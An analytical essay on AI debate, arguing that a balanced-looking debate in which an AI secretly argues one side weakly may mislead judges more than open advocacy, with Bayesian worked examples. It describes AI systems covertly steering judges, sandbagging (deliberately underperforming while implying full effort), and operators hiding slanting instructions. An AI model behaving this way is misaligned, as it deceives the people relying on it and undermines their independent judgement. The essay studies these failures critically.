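# Balanced-looking AI debates in which one side is secretly handicapped: why hidden steering may be worse than open advocacy, and what can be done

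## What a balanced AI debate promises and how one side can be handicapped

In an AI debate, AI systems argue opposing positions on a question before someone who has to form a view. The system arguing a position is its advocate, and the person or group listening is the judge. Sometimes a single system plays both advocates. Researchers first proposed such debates as a way for people to supervise machines that know more than they do. More recently, some have looked to AI argument to help citizens with moral and political disagreements. Both uses depend on each side getting a proper hearing, and a system can fail to provide one without disclosing this.

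Suppose a citizens' panel must vote on whether the law should let doctors help patients die when their illness is painful but not fatal. The members first ask an AI system to debate the question. Its reply has two headings of the same size, "The case for" and "The case against". The case for has three developed arguments, each with a principle, an example and an answer to the obvious objection. The case against has four bullet points like "some people worry about pressure on disabled patients, though safeguards may address this". Nothing in the reply is false, but the system could have written the second half as well as the first, and nobody has told the panel that it didn't.

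### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI in *AI safety via debate*, as a way to train systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a way to safely take advice from highly capable systems. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim.

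Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. At this point the judge has heard only a few of the enormous number of remarks that might bear on the choice. Irving and colleagues picture all the possible remarks as a tree that branches at every reply. They argue that a single path through the tree is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose the path, because the losing agent would have used a better reply if one existed.

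Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. Let H be a quick check that the judge can run. An agent arguing alone can establish claims of the form ∃x H(q, x): for question q, some argument x passes the check. With an opponent, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some argument x passes whatever reply y the opponent makes. This form covers harder questions, and each further round adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, a judge limited to quick checks can in principle settle any problem in the class called PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. This is only an analogy, but it shows that debate's strength depends on the opponent. The judge can conclude that x passes every reply only if the opponent would have found a reply that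 defeats x, had there been one. If the opponent holds back, the judge learns only that no good reply came, and may take this to mean that none exists.

The agents must therefore be about equally strong, since one that is much stronger could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues make them equally able by running both from the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Equal effort comes from the rules of the game. Training rewards each agent for winning, and each picks its own answer, so neither has to defend an answer it would not have chosen. In the panel's debate, however, one system writes both halves, nobody rewards it for making "The case against" win, and the panel fixed the sides in advance.

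There is some evidence that debate works when both sides compete. In the first test, an honest program and a dishonest one argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. They did this by revealing single pixels to a simple classifier, which acted as judge. With six pixels, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them. The evidence from human judges is newer and more modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

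Training had inclined the model in that experiment towards truthfulness, and Carro and colleagues saw a risk that the two debaters would drift towards a shared position and express it in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to a line of reasoning consistent with its side. Even though the debaters had identical weights, the experimenters did not assume that both positions would get a real defence.

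### From checkable answers to moral questions

All these tests relied on questions with known answers. Irving and colleagues remarked in 2018 that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it on complex moral questions, and they asked for experiments on value judgements. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) explains that debate is most useful where there is no other source of truth, which is also where nobody can measure whether it produced the correct answer. The same paper expresses the hope that misleading arguments will lose as long as the two sides are "reasonably well matched", but notes that debate may amplify a judge's biases as readily as their strengths. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that the need for a known answer undercuts the use of debate in contested domains altogether.

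A handicap is also harder to detect without an answer key. If an experimenter secretly weakened the correct side of a debate about chemistry, the judges' accuracy would probably fall, and the results would show it. In a debate about assisted dying, the judges' accuracy can't be measured, so that warning sign is missing.

People who still want AI to argue about moral questions tend to give it a different purpose. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, describe CONSIDER, a prototype that presents users with the opposing view on a polarising issue. Their reasons come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*: the opposing view may be right, it may be wrong but contain part of the truth, and even if it is wholly wrong, answering it helps people better understand what they already believe. A weak version of the opposing view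 does little to provide these benefits. A panel member who rebuts four hedged bullet points has hardly tested her own position, and she may never have seen the consideration that would have changed it.

### Why the stakes may be high

Some philosophers expect AI advisers to help with decisions much larger than a panel's. In his book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable disasters, would take time to work out what it values before making irreversible choices. The *long reflection* entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, lists suggested lengths from centuries to perhaps a million years. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that AI could compress much of this thinking into a few years. As a reason to reflect first, the essay says that if people had settled other star systems a few hundred years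 ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

Errors of theory could do as much harm. Suppose that under one ethical theory, a population's value depends on its total welfare, while under another it depends only on how far each life is above or below some threshold. An immense population of barely happy minds might then be very good under the first theory and very bad under the second. If advisers argued one theory well and the other badly, the people deciding might commit permanently without having heard the better case.

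*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes that people at first make such decisions mostly in consultation with AI, and eventually leave most of them to it. That would give whoever shapes the AI's advice a great deal of influence. The philosopher Will MacAskill said in a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that a handful of AI companies currently determine how these systems use their discretion. *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* argues that trust in an adviser disappears once somebody writes its conclusion beforehand.

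One objection to the long reflection, recorded in its EA Forum entry, is that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions, including on space settlement and global governance, the very decisions the reflection was supposed to inform. But people who reject the idea still have reason to care about lopsided debates. Wiblin says hundreds of millions of people already turn to AI on personal matters, including political opinions.

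### Four arrangements

The panel could have been given any of four arrangements. In a *full-effort debate*, each side gets the strongest case its advocate can make. The panel actually received a debate with a *hidden handicap*, in which one side gets reduced effort without the judge's knowledge. The handicap need not be intentional. In a *disclosed gap*, the case against is missing or the system argued it with limits, and the panel is told so in a notice. *Open advocacy* is argument by someone the audience knows is arguing only one side, such as a barrister or the writer of a campaign leaflet.

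A debate with a hidden handicap can contain exactly the same arguments as one with a disclosed gap, and differ only in what the panel knows about it. Open advocacy may well give the panel less than the handicapped debate does. A leaflet for assisted dying need not mention the opposing case, whereas the handicapped debate offers at least four bullet points. Anyone who thinks the handicapped debate is still worse than the leaflet therefore needs to explain why.

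### Forms and sources of a handicap

An advocate can fall short of its best in several ways. It may give fewer arguments or use weaker evidence, such as an anecdote instead of a large survey. It may add caveats to one side's claims and state the other side's plainly. It may leave out the best argument. For the panel, that could be the argument that a legal option to die affects everyone eligible for it, including patients who never wanted the choice and must now justify continuing to live. Or it may caricature the position, so that opponents of assisted dying appear to have no motive except religious obedience. Anyone can count arguments or notice repeated phrases like "some people feel", but readers can't tell from the text that an argument was omitted unless they already know it.

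Often nobody will have intended the imbalance. Developers train their systems to refuse some requests, which means stating that they won't do all or part of a task. But when a user asks for both sides of a question, a system trained this way may neither refuse nor fully comply. It may write a case for each side but make one weak, when it could have written "I will not argue this" instead.

Values absorbed in training can have the same effect, even without a refusal policy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, staged debates between AI models on moral dilemmas and other questions without agreed answers. The models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured. This result is suggestive, but the judge was also an AI model, and in a separate comparison another AI judge rated arguments against a model's leanings as higher in quality.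 Henselmans and colleagues cite earlier work on factual questions in which debaters on the incorrect side tended to concede.

The tilt can also be deliberate. A developer can train it in, or an operator, meaning a business that builds its product on a developer's model, can add a standing instruction to keep one side short, which the panel will never see. Wiblin raised this sort of fear with MacAskill, saying that a user who does not share the values behind a system may wonder what subtle changes it is making to its answers to push people around. *Steering* means moving a judge towards a conclusion by shaping which arguments the judge hears and how well the advocates make them. *Sandbagging* is narrower. It means deliberately doing a task worse than one can while implying that it is one's best, so a system that argues badly because of an unnoticed leaning is not sandbagging. The difference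 matters a good deal for blame and repair, but the panel may receive the same four bullet points in either case.

A thin case does not prove a handicap, because some positions have less to support them. Carro and colleagues allowed for this in their 2025 experiments by having models argue both positions in their simultaneous debates. A full-effort debate on whether people may torture animals for amusement should be lopsided, and an advocate who padded the weaker side until it matched would also mislead the judge. Full effort doesn't guarantee that the better position looks better, either. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes the "obfuscated arguments" problem, in which the debater on the wrong side builds an argument so long and complicated that the debater on the right side cannot find a short rebuttal, even though neither is holding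 back. An advocate's effort has to be measured against the strongest case it could have made for the same position in the same space, so comparing the lengths of the two cases cannot show whether one side was handicapped. But the judge sees only the case that the advocate made, and a moral question has no answer key to suggest that a stronger one was available.

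## The case that a hidden handicap is worse than open advocacy

The argument that the panel's debate on assisted dying was worse than a campaign leaflet, despite its four bullet points for the other side, has five premises:

1. From a balanced format, a judge infers that each side had its best case.
2. The judge therefore lowers their guard and stops looking for missing arguments.
3. A hidden handicap makes the judge's inference false.
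4. The resulting verdict has an authority that an open advocate never claims.
5. Nobody can contest a handicap that nobody can see.

Philosophers, courts and critics of AI have each made parts of this argument, often while discussing other subjects. Some of its premises are true only in a narrower form.

### What a judge infers from a balanced format

In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that people cannot claim to understand their own opinions until they have heard the opposing arguments from people who believe them, "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them". Hearing their own teachers state those arguments and attach refutations is not enough. The panel's bullet point about disabled patients presents the opposing argument as such a teacher would, with a reassurance about safeguards in the same sentence.

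Taken literally, this standard would rule out any debate in which an AI system argues a position it does not hold, but Mill relaxes it where an important truth has no living opponents. He wants people to imagine opponents and supply them with the strongest arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could find. Effort can therefore substitute for belief when there are no believers to ask. Assisted dying has many real opponents, and Mill would presumably have wanted the panel to hear from some of them in person. On his terms, an AI debate is a substitute for that meeting, and its value depends on how hard the AI tries to make the opponents' case.

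Developers encourage people to expect this effort. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should give the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms that people who hold those views would recognise and support. Its example of failure is a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other.

Still, "best case" is a lot to infer from two headings. Contributors to a newspaper's for-and-against column have a word limit and a deadline, and few readers expect either to write the best possible defence of their view. Readers do expect the editor to treat both contributors alike. Premise 1 is therefore safer if the judge infers only that both sides received comparable effort. This change weakens the argument little, because a handicap consists of reduced effort for one side. If both sides were equally perfunctory,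 the debate would be poor, but it would not mislead the panel about which position had more to support it.

### The lowered guard

Someone who reads a leaflet supporting assisted dying knows that she has heard one side. Mill thinks that a person who does not know the opposing reasons ought to suspend judgement. She may judge anyway, but nothing in the leaflet suggests that she has grounds to. A panel member who has read "The case against" believes she now knows the opposing reasons. She asked for a debate so that she would not have to search for the arguments herself, so it is sensible for her to stop searching once she has it.

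Larson's *The AI Ethics Illusion* makes a related complaint about language models. They will explain utilitarianism, virtue ethics or moral relativism to anyone who asks, and so seem to offer a broad range of moral thought. But when the same user asks whether to say something harsh to a partner, the answer follows values the designers chose. Larson thinks the openness of the first conversation "disarms us from seeing the constraint" in the second. His claim comes from using the systems, not from an experiment, and it compares abstract theory with personal advice, not two sides of a debate. The psychology he describes could well be the same in both cases.

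Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people weigh the reasons an AI adviser gives for its moral advice or simply defer to it. They used everyday dilemmas in which a person can act selfishly or help someone else. In one study, participants received a recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or patently absurd ones. Good reasons made the advice no more persuasive than no reasons did, and absurd ones may have made it less persuasive. In another study, participants read advice written by a language model but attributed to either a model or a human philosopher. They rated the human advisers as more trustworthy, but the advice was equally persuasive under either label.

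These results only partly support premise 2. If people accept a bare recommendation so readily, their guard is already low without a debate, and the premise requires that a balanced format lower it further. Landes and colleagues did not measure this, because they tested one adviser at a time. Their participants may still have been able to notice an absurd reason, but that defence doesn't work against an omission, and the panel's four bullet points contain nothing absurd. A sensible judge would plausibly relax after hearing both sides, but experiments are needed to measure how much more she relaxes than the reader of a leaflet.

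### A false impression without a false sentence

Once the judge has inferred comparable effort, premise 3 is true almost by definition. Every sentence in the panel's debate was true, but because the panel assumes the system tried equally hard on both sides, they will wrongly take the short case against as evidence that its defenders have little to say. A leaflet that omits the opposing case gives no such evidence, because leaflets normally omit it. Four bullet points can therefore leave the panel worse informed than none would have, even if they reason carefully from the assumption of equal effort.

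The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas has a category for this sort of conduct, concealed strategic action. His early criticism of technocracy, or government by scientific experts and bureaucracy, already separated communicative action from action that simply selects efficient means to an end, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. A lecture published by ATLAS.ti, a maker of research software, summarises his further distinction between understanding-oriented and strategic action. In understanding-oriented action, people engage with each other without ulterior motives and leave each other free to decide. In strategic action, they pursue their goals with or without the other person's consent. Strategic action is open when someone bullies or offers a reward, and concealed when someone pretends to seek understanding.

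A campaigner with a leaflet is openly strategic, though in a milder way than a bully. A developer who trains a system to favor one side and presents its output as a debate is acting strategically while pretending to seek understanding. Habermas's scheme also covers people who do this without knowing it. The lecture calls this distorted communication, and calls the knowing form deliberate manipulation.

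The unknowing form matters because many handicaps are unintended. A reader commenting on Larson's essay argued that training language models on pooled human ratings pulls their answers towards whatever the raters liked overall, and that a user may experience this pull as a value somebody has imposed. Mill makes a similar allowance for human debaters in *On Liberty*. He counts suppressing arguments and misrepresenting the opposing view among the gravest offences in discussion, but adds that people so often commit them in perfect good faith that one can rarely call them culpable.

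### Authority from a fair procedure

Premise 4 concerns what people do with the verdict. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the deliberative poll as a standard for judging AI's influence on opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them vetted and balanced materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again. Hewitt and colleagues like this standard because people who disagree about where opinion should move can still agree that this is a legitimate way to move it.

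A handicapped debate can gain the same kind of authority without earning it. The panel can tell people who dislike its vote that it heard both sides, whereas saying it had read a leaflet would persuade nobody. Mill's account explains why hearing both sides carries weight. He distinguishes presuming an opinion true because it has survived every opportunity to contest it from assuming it true in order to prevent its refutation, and he thinks only the first justifies acting on the opinion. After a handicapped debate, the panel believes that the case for assisted dying has survived a serious challenge, when it has faced only a weak one.

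Mill notes that even the Catholic Church listens to a devil's advocate before it declares someone a saint. If the devil's advocate secretly went easy on a candidate, the hearing would make the faithful more confident that the candidate was holy without giving them any better evidence.

Checking the result of an AI debate is not enough to show that the procedure was fair, because a system could move people in the same direction as fair deliberation by quite different means. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans hold one-to-one conversations with six AI models, most of them about policy proposals and the rest, as a control, about travel. Across 65 proposals, the average shifts in opinion after the policy conversations correlated with the shifts in earlier deliberative polls. That is reassuring about those models, but as Hewitt and colleagues point out, a similar shift does not show that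 a similar process produced it. For instance, the spread of opinions narrowed in the polls but widened slightly after the AI conversations, although the widening did not differ significantly from that in the control group.

Premise 4 is strongest when a panel, an ethics committee or a legislature relies on a debate to justify a decision to other people. It does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot about assisted dying out of curiosity and tells nobody what she concluded, because she claims no authority for her conclusion.

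### What the judge can see

The reader who commented on Larson's essay also drew the contrast behind premise 5. A system's refusal "is visible and so can be contested", whereas steering leads the user towards a resolution while still looking like deliberation, and an ordinary user will find it much harder to catch. If the system had written "I will not argue this" under the second heading, the panel could have complained, postponed the vote or invited an opponent of assisted dying to speak. A leaflet can also be challenged, since the other side knows whom to answer and can print its own.

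The handicap can sometimes be detected, so "nobody can see" is too strong. Anyone who knows the missing argument may notice its absence. An outsider can also make the same request on behalf of two opposing positions and compare the answers, as Anthropic does when it tests its models for political bias. The defensible version of premise 5 is that the judge usually can't see the handicap while making the decision. That is still a serious problem when the decision can't be undone, because an auditor who finds the imbalance later will be too late to help.

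Anthropic treats three behaviors as failures to respect the user's independence: openly arguing better for one side, doing so subtly, and refusing to engage with some arguments. It does not rank hidden steering as worse than open refusal, so one can agree with Anthropic without thinking that hidden steering is the worst of the three.

### Is it manipulation?

A quicker way to condemn the handicapped debate would be to call it manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In their explanation, which Klenk quotes in *(Online) Manipulation*, the target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. A person who hands over a wallet at gunpoint knows why. If this definition is right, the handicapped debate can be manipulation, but an openly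 partisan leaflet cannot.

Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of his examples, taken from Barnhill, a father who does not want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, even though she may see clearly what he is doing. In another, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children.

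He also has an objection that does not depend on examples. If manipulation must stay hidden, a target who sees through it has not been manipulated. Whether manipulation took place would then depend on how alert the target was, and victims who could have caught it would seem partly at fault. Governments might also conclude that they should educate the public and leave the manipulators alone. In the panel's case, if a suspicious member noticed how thin the bullet points were, the manipulation would count only as a failed attempt.

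On Klenk's account, manipulators aim to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, and don't care whether the method reveals any reasons the person may have for it. This definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden. A campaigner who would print anything that worked is therefore a manipulator too, so the definition doesn't clearly separate the rigged debate from the leaflet. A handicap that arises from an unnoticed leaning may not count as manipulation, because the definition requires someone to have an aim.

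Much of the argument still holds despite this objection. Klenk accepts that hidden influence involves deception in a broad sense, because it misleads people about the influencer's aims or methods. He also accepts that there is something worrying about being kept uninformed on matters that concern one's own life. Neither point requires manipulation to be hidden by definition, so the argument is stronger without the word "manipulation". An open advocate may also manipulate, but the handicapped debate gives the judge a false belief about how the two cases were written, which stops her from correcting for the difference.

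This added deception does not always make a hidden handicap worse than open advocacy. A ruthless leaflet could easily do more harm than a slightly uneven debate. Klenk quotes the philosopher Allen Wood, who finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived. The argument is strongest when the debate and the leaflet are otherwise alike, with the same arguments, omissions and audience.

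### Sham contests in court

American courts have had to decide what to do about lawsuits that only look like contests. In *United States v. Johnson* (1943), a tenant sued his landlord for charging more rent than wartime price controls allowed. The landlord argued that the price-control statute was unconstitutional, and the trial court agreed. But the landlord had asked the tenant to bring the suit. The tenant had sued under a fictitious name and had neither paid nor met the lawyer who appeared for him. He had not read the complaint, and he learned from a newspaper how much he was suing for.

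The Supreme Court set the judgment aside even though the government, which had stepped in to defend the statute, did not claim that anyone had given the court false facts. It held that the two parties had no genuine dispute, and that a court cannot safely decide a case without one, especially when the validity of a law is at stake. It did not need to ask whether a real opponent of the landlord would have won.

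In *United States v. Cronic* (1984), the trial court had given a young property lawyer 25 days to prepare the defence in a fraud case that the government had investigated for more than four years. The Supreme Court ruled that these circumstances alone did not show that the trial was unfair. But it also said that if a defence lawyer entirely fails to subject the prosecution's case to "meaningful adversarial testing", courts should presume unfairness without proof that the outcome would have changed.

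Both cases support the idea that a sham contest is wrong in itself, whether or not the result is mistaken. *Johnson* is the closer parallel, because one party had arranged both sides of the case, much as one system wrote both halves of the panel's debate. *Cronic* offers weaker support, because its presumption covers a defence that fails entirely, and four bullet points are still a defence, though a feeble one. For ordinary bad lawyering, the Court held on the same day in *Strickland v. Washington* that the defendant must show a reasonable probability of a different result. Under that standard, the panel would have to show that a fuller case against assisted dying might well have changed its vote.

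The analogy with courts also fails in more basic ways. The right to a lawyer belongs to a defendant who may go to prison, but a position on assisted dying has no rights, and the people wronged by the debate are its judges. A court's judgment binds the parties, whereas the panel could have read something else and a private user can ignore the debate. The panel is worse off than a court in another respect, because a convicted defendant has every reason to look for flaws in the trial and can appeal, while no one lost the panel's debate and so no one has a similar motive to examine it. The court cases help to show that a sham contest is a distinct wrong. They don't show whether it is worse than open advocacy, because no court would treat open advocacy, such as a leaflet, as a trial, and so the cases never compare the two.

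### Harm to the judge and harm to later debates

A hidden handicap wrongs the judge as soon as she relies on the debate, even if she never finds out and her verdict is correct. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, Mill calls a true opinion that nobody has properly contested "a dead dogma, not a living truth", and warns that such beliefs tend to give way before the slightest semblance of an argument. If the law should in fact allow assisted dying in the cases before the panel, the members who voted for it would be right, but they might have no answer when they later faced a capable opponent.

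Later debates suffer only once people discover a handicap or suspect one. A judge who has learned of one rigged debate won't be able to tell from the next short case whether the position is weak or the advocate held back. Even when a debate ought to be lopsided, like the one about torturing animals for amusement, a suspicious audience might take the imbalance as a sign of tampering and give the losing side undeserved credit. This harms honest advocates and their audiences, who had nothing to do with the original deception. Exposing a slanted leaflet does less damage of this kind, because readers never relied on leaflets for balance.

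It is uncertain how much trust people would withdraw after a scandal. In a further study by Landes and colleagues, some participants first used a model that the researchers had altered to give inappropriate and tangential advice, while others used one that gave good advice. Both groups then received moral advice that seemed to come from the model they had already used. The model's earlier performance had no effect on how much this advice persuaded them. But the bad advice was openly bad, and nobody learned that a system had deceived them, so a public scandal might have a much larger effect. If earlier experiences do influence people so little, both honest and rigged debates would keep their audiences after a scandal.

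## How a hidden handicap misleads a careful judge: a worked example

This example shows how far a hidden handicap can mislead a judge who reasons correctly. The figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Position A is that the law should allow assisted dying in the panel's cases, and position B is that it should not. A panel member starts with no leaning, so she gives B a 50% chance of being better supported. "Better supported" can mean the position she would favor after hearing the best case for each, so the example works even if moral questions have no true answers in any deeper sense. The case for A stays fixed, while the case for B comes out either strong or weak.

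Suppose a full-effort advocate produces a strong case for B 80% of the time when B is the better supported position and 40% of the time when it is not, since a skilled advocate can often make a poor position look good. A handicap halves both figures, to 40% and 20%.

### After one weak case

Imagine 200 such debates, with B the better supported position in 100 of them. A full-effort advocate writes 20 weak cases in those 100 debates and 60 in the other 100. B is therefore the better supported position in only 20 of the 80 debates with a weak case. A judge who reads a weak case and assumes full effort should fall from 50% to 25%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

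P(B | weak) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25

A handicapped advocate writes 60 weak cases in the first 100 debates and 80 in the second. B is now the better supported position in 60 of 140, so a judge who knows about the handicap should fall only to 43%. A third judge learns only that the system will not argue B, for reasons unrelated to B's merits. She has no new evidence and stays at 50%. (If she suspects that systems decline to argue only bad positions, the refusal itself will lower her view of B.)

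The first two judges may have read the same four bullet points. Their estimates differ by 18 percentage points because one judge has a false belief about how the system wrote those points.

A strong case raises both judges' confidence in B to 67%. The handicap makes strong cases rarer, but they are still twice as likely when B is the better-supported position as when it isn't, so all the harm comes from weak cases.

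| What happened | What the judge believes | After a strong case for B | After a weak case for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | Full effort | 67% | 25% | 50% |
| Handicap | Full effort | 67% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Handicap | Handicap | 67% | 43% | 50% |
| B not argued | B not argued | – | – | 50% |

The last column averages over many debates. A judge with accurate beliefs about the procedure should end, on average, where she began, because if she knew the evidence would push her one way, she would already have moved. Handicapped advocates write 60 strong cases and 140 weak ones in 200 debates, so the deceived judge's average is (60 × 67% + 140 × 25%) / 200, or 37.5%, which is 12.5 points below where she began. When B is the better supported position, she ends at about 42% on average, instead of the 58% she would reach if the advocate made a full effort. When B is not, she ends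 at 33% instead of 42%. The handicap therefore lowers her belief in B by about twice as much when B is the better supported position.

Suspecting a handicap helps her only partly. If she thinks one is as likely as not, a weak case takes her to 36%, and her average over handicapped debates rises to about 45%. But if the advocates were making a full effort, the same suspicion raises her average to about 55%, which is too favorable to B. Unless she can tell the two kinds of debate apart, reducing one error increases the other.

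### Comparison with a leaflet

With open advocacy, a reader gets a leaflet for A instead of a debate. The campaigner who wrote it can always make a strong-looking case, so the leaflet would look equally good whichever position was better supported. It is therefore no evidence for either position, and a reader who understands this stays at 50% on B. She is *discounting*, which means giving an argument less weight because she knows its source is partial. A reader who does not discount treats the leaflet as she would a strong case from an honest, full-effort advocate for A. Such a case is twice as likely if A is the better supported position, so she falls to 33% on B.

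That is lower than the deceived judge's average of 37.5%. A completely credulous reader would therefore be better off, on average, with the handicapped debate. The leaflet moves her 16.7 points and the debate moves her 12.5. If she discounts a fraction d of the leaflet's effect, the leaflet moves her less when

(1 − d) × 16.7 < 12.5, which means d > 0.25.

So open advocacy misleads less than this hidden handicap only if readers discount more than a quarter of the shift. Experiments are needed to measure how much real readers discount it.

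The threshold depends heavily on how severe the handicap is. The debate's average shift is 25 points multiplied by the share of strong cases that the handicap removes. If it removes a tenth of them, the shift is only 2.5 points, and the leaflet does less damage only to readers who discount more than 85% of it. If it removes two-thirds, the debate moves the judge as far as the leaflet moves someone who believes every word. In this model, hidden handicaps are therefore worse than open advocacy only if the handicaps are large or the readers are sceptical.

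The panel did get a weak case, so the average may seem to understate how misleading its debate was. After a weak case, the deceived judge's estimate falls 25 points, more than that of the credulous reader of the leaflet. But about 7 of those points are justified, because even a handicapped advocate writes weak cases more often for a weak position. That leaves about 18 unjustified points, close to the leaflet's 17.

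Counting correct votes gives a different ranking. Suppose the judge must vote for the position she thinks is more likely to be better supported. She votes correctly in 70% of full-effort debates, 60% of handicapped debates, and 50% of cases where she has only the uninformative leaflet. The handicapped debate still gives her some information because she sometimes still sees a strong case for B. Telling her about the handicap would not change her vote, since 43% and 25% are both below half.

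After a weak case, the deceived judge is 75% sure of A, when she should be only 57% sure given the handicap. If the panel had agreed to change the law only when it was at least two-thirds sure, the deceived judge would go ahead, while a judge who knew about the handicap would wait.

### What the model leaves out

Holding A's case fixed simplifies the arithmetic, but it treats the two arrangements differently, because the leaflet's reader reacts to the case for A and the debate's judge does not. Suppose instead that A's advocate in the debate also makes a full effort, with the same 80% and 40% chances of a strong case, and that the strength of each case depends only on which position is better supported. The deceived judge then weighs both cases and ends at 39% on average. The leaflet is now less misleading than the debate once readers discount about 36% of it, instead of 25%. The general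 result still holds, but the 25% figure should not be applied to real audiences.

Real cases also come in more than two strengths, and real judges bring their own knowledge. A panel member who has worked with disabled patients may supply the missing argument herself. The informed judge in the model knows exactly how much the handicap reduced the chance of a strong case, but a real judge told only that one side "may be incomplete" would have to guess. The model also measures only changes in belief, so it leaves out whether the panel understands the position it rejects and the authority its vote gains from having heard both sides.

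### Why scepticism can make things worse

Economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from people who want to influence her and choose what to show her. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional view that competition between such people brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about both the matter and what the interested parties want.

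Suppose a used-car seller has an inspection report that grades the car from 1 to 10. She can withhold the report but cannot forge it. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers will then assume that anyone who keeps quiet has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 will show hers too, and the same reasoning continues down the scale, a process economists call unravelling. Buyers end up treating silence as a sign of the lowest grade, so they learn the car's quality even though their only source is a self-interested seller.

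The buyers' scepticism works because they know that the seller has a report and wants a high price. Similarly, a careful reader of the leaflet knows what the campaigner wants, so she can treat anything missing from the leaflet as probably unhelpful to A. In the handicapped debate, the judge wrongly assumes that the advocate for B wants to make B look as good as possible, so she concludes that any argument it did not give does not exist. A less thoughtful judge, who took each bullet point at face value and never asked why there were only four, would hardly lower her opinion of B, so the handicap does most harm to someone who reasons well from the false assumption.

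Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough when the decision-maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, described one way opposed parties can make up for a judge's weaknesses. In their idealised model of a civil trial, each litigant pays to gather statistical evidence and shows the jury only a selection. The jury is biased from the start and naively treats this selection as a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would support, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

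In these models, a judge can reach a sound verdict from biased sources either by knowing what each advocate wants or by hearing advocates who both make a real effort. A hidden handicap stops one advocate from making a real effort and misleads the judge about what the advocates want. The leaflet's reader has no second advocate either, but knows whose side the writer is on. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* shows that a decision-maker may prefer advice from one biased expert alone, even when another, biased the opposite way, is available.

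All of this applies only loosely to moral debate, because Milgrom and Roberts assume information that the decision-maker can verify, like the car's grade. The panel can check a statistic about how many patients changed their minds, but it cannot check in the same way how much weight to give the pressure on people who never wanted the choice.

### Faint praise

The fall from 50% to 25% may look odd, because the judge read four points in favour of B and became less confident in it. People read letters of reference the same way. If a mathematics teacher recommends a pupil for a mathematics degree and writes only that he is punctual, the reader suspects that he is not good at mathematics. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013) argue in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* that the reader is drawing an inference from critical missing evidence, and that Bayes' theorem can accommodate it.

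Their earlier conference paper gives the condition. Let h be the claim that the pupil is a good mathematician, and n the referee's silence about his mathematics. According to Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, the letter lowers the reader's opinion when

P(n | h) < P(n | not-h),

that is, when the referee would be less likely to stay silent about a good mathematician than about a poor one. This holds for a referee who knows the pupil, wants to help him and will not lie. It fails for one who knows nothing about his mathematics, whose silence is equally likely either way. In the panel's debate, silence is the absence of a strong case for B. The judge who assumes full effort puts its probability at 20% if B is the better supported position and 60% if it is not. The handicap raises these to 60% and 80%, which are much closer together, so the silence means much less than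 she thinks.

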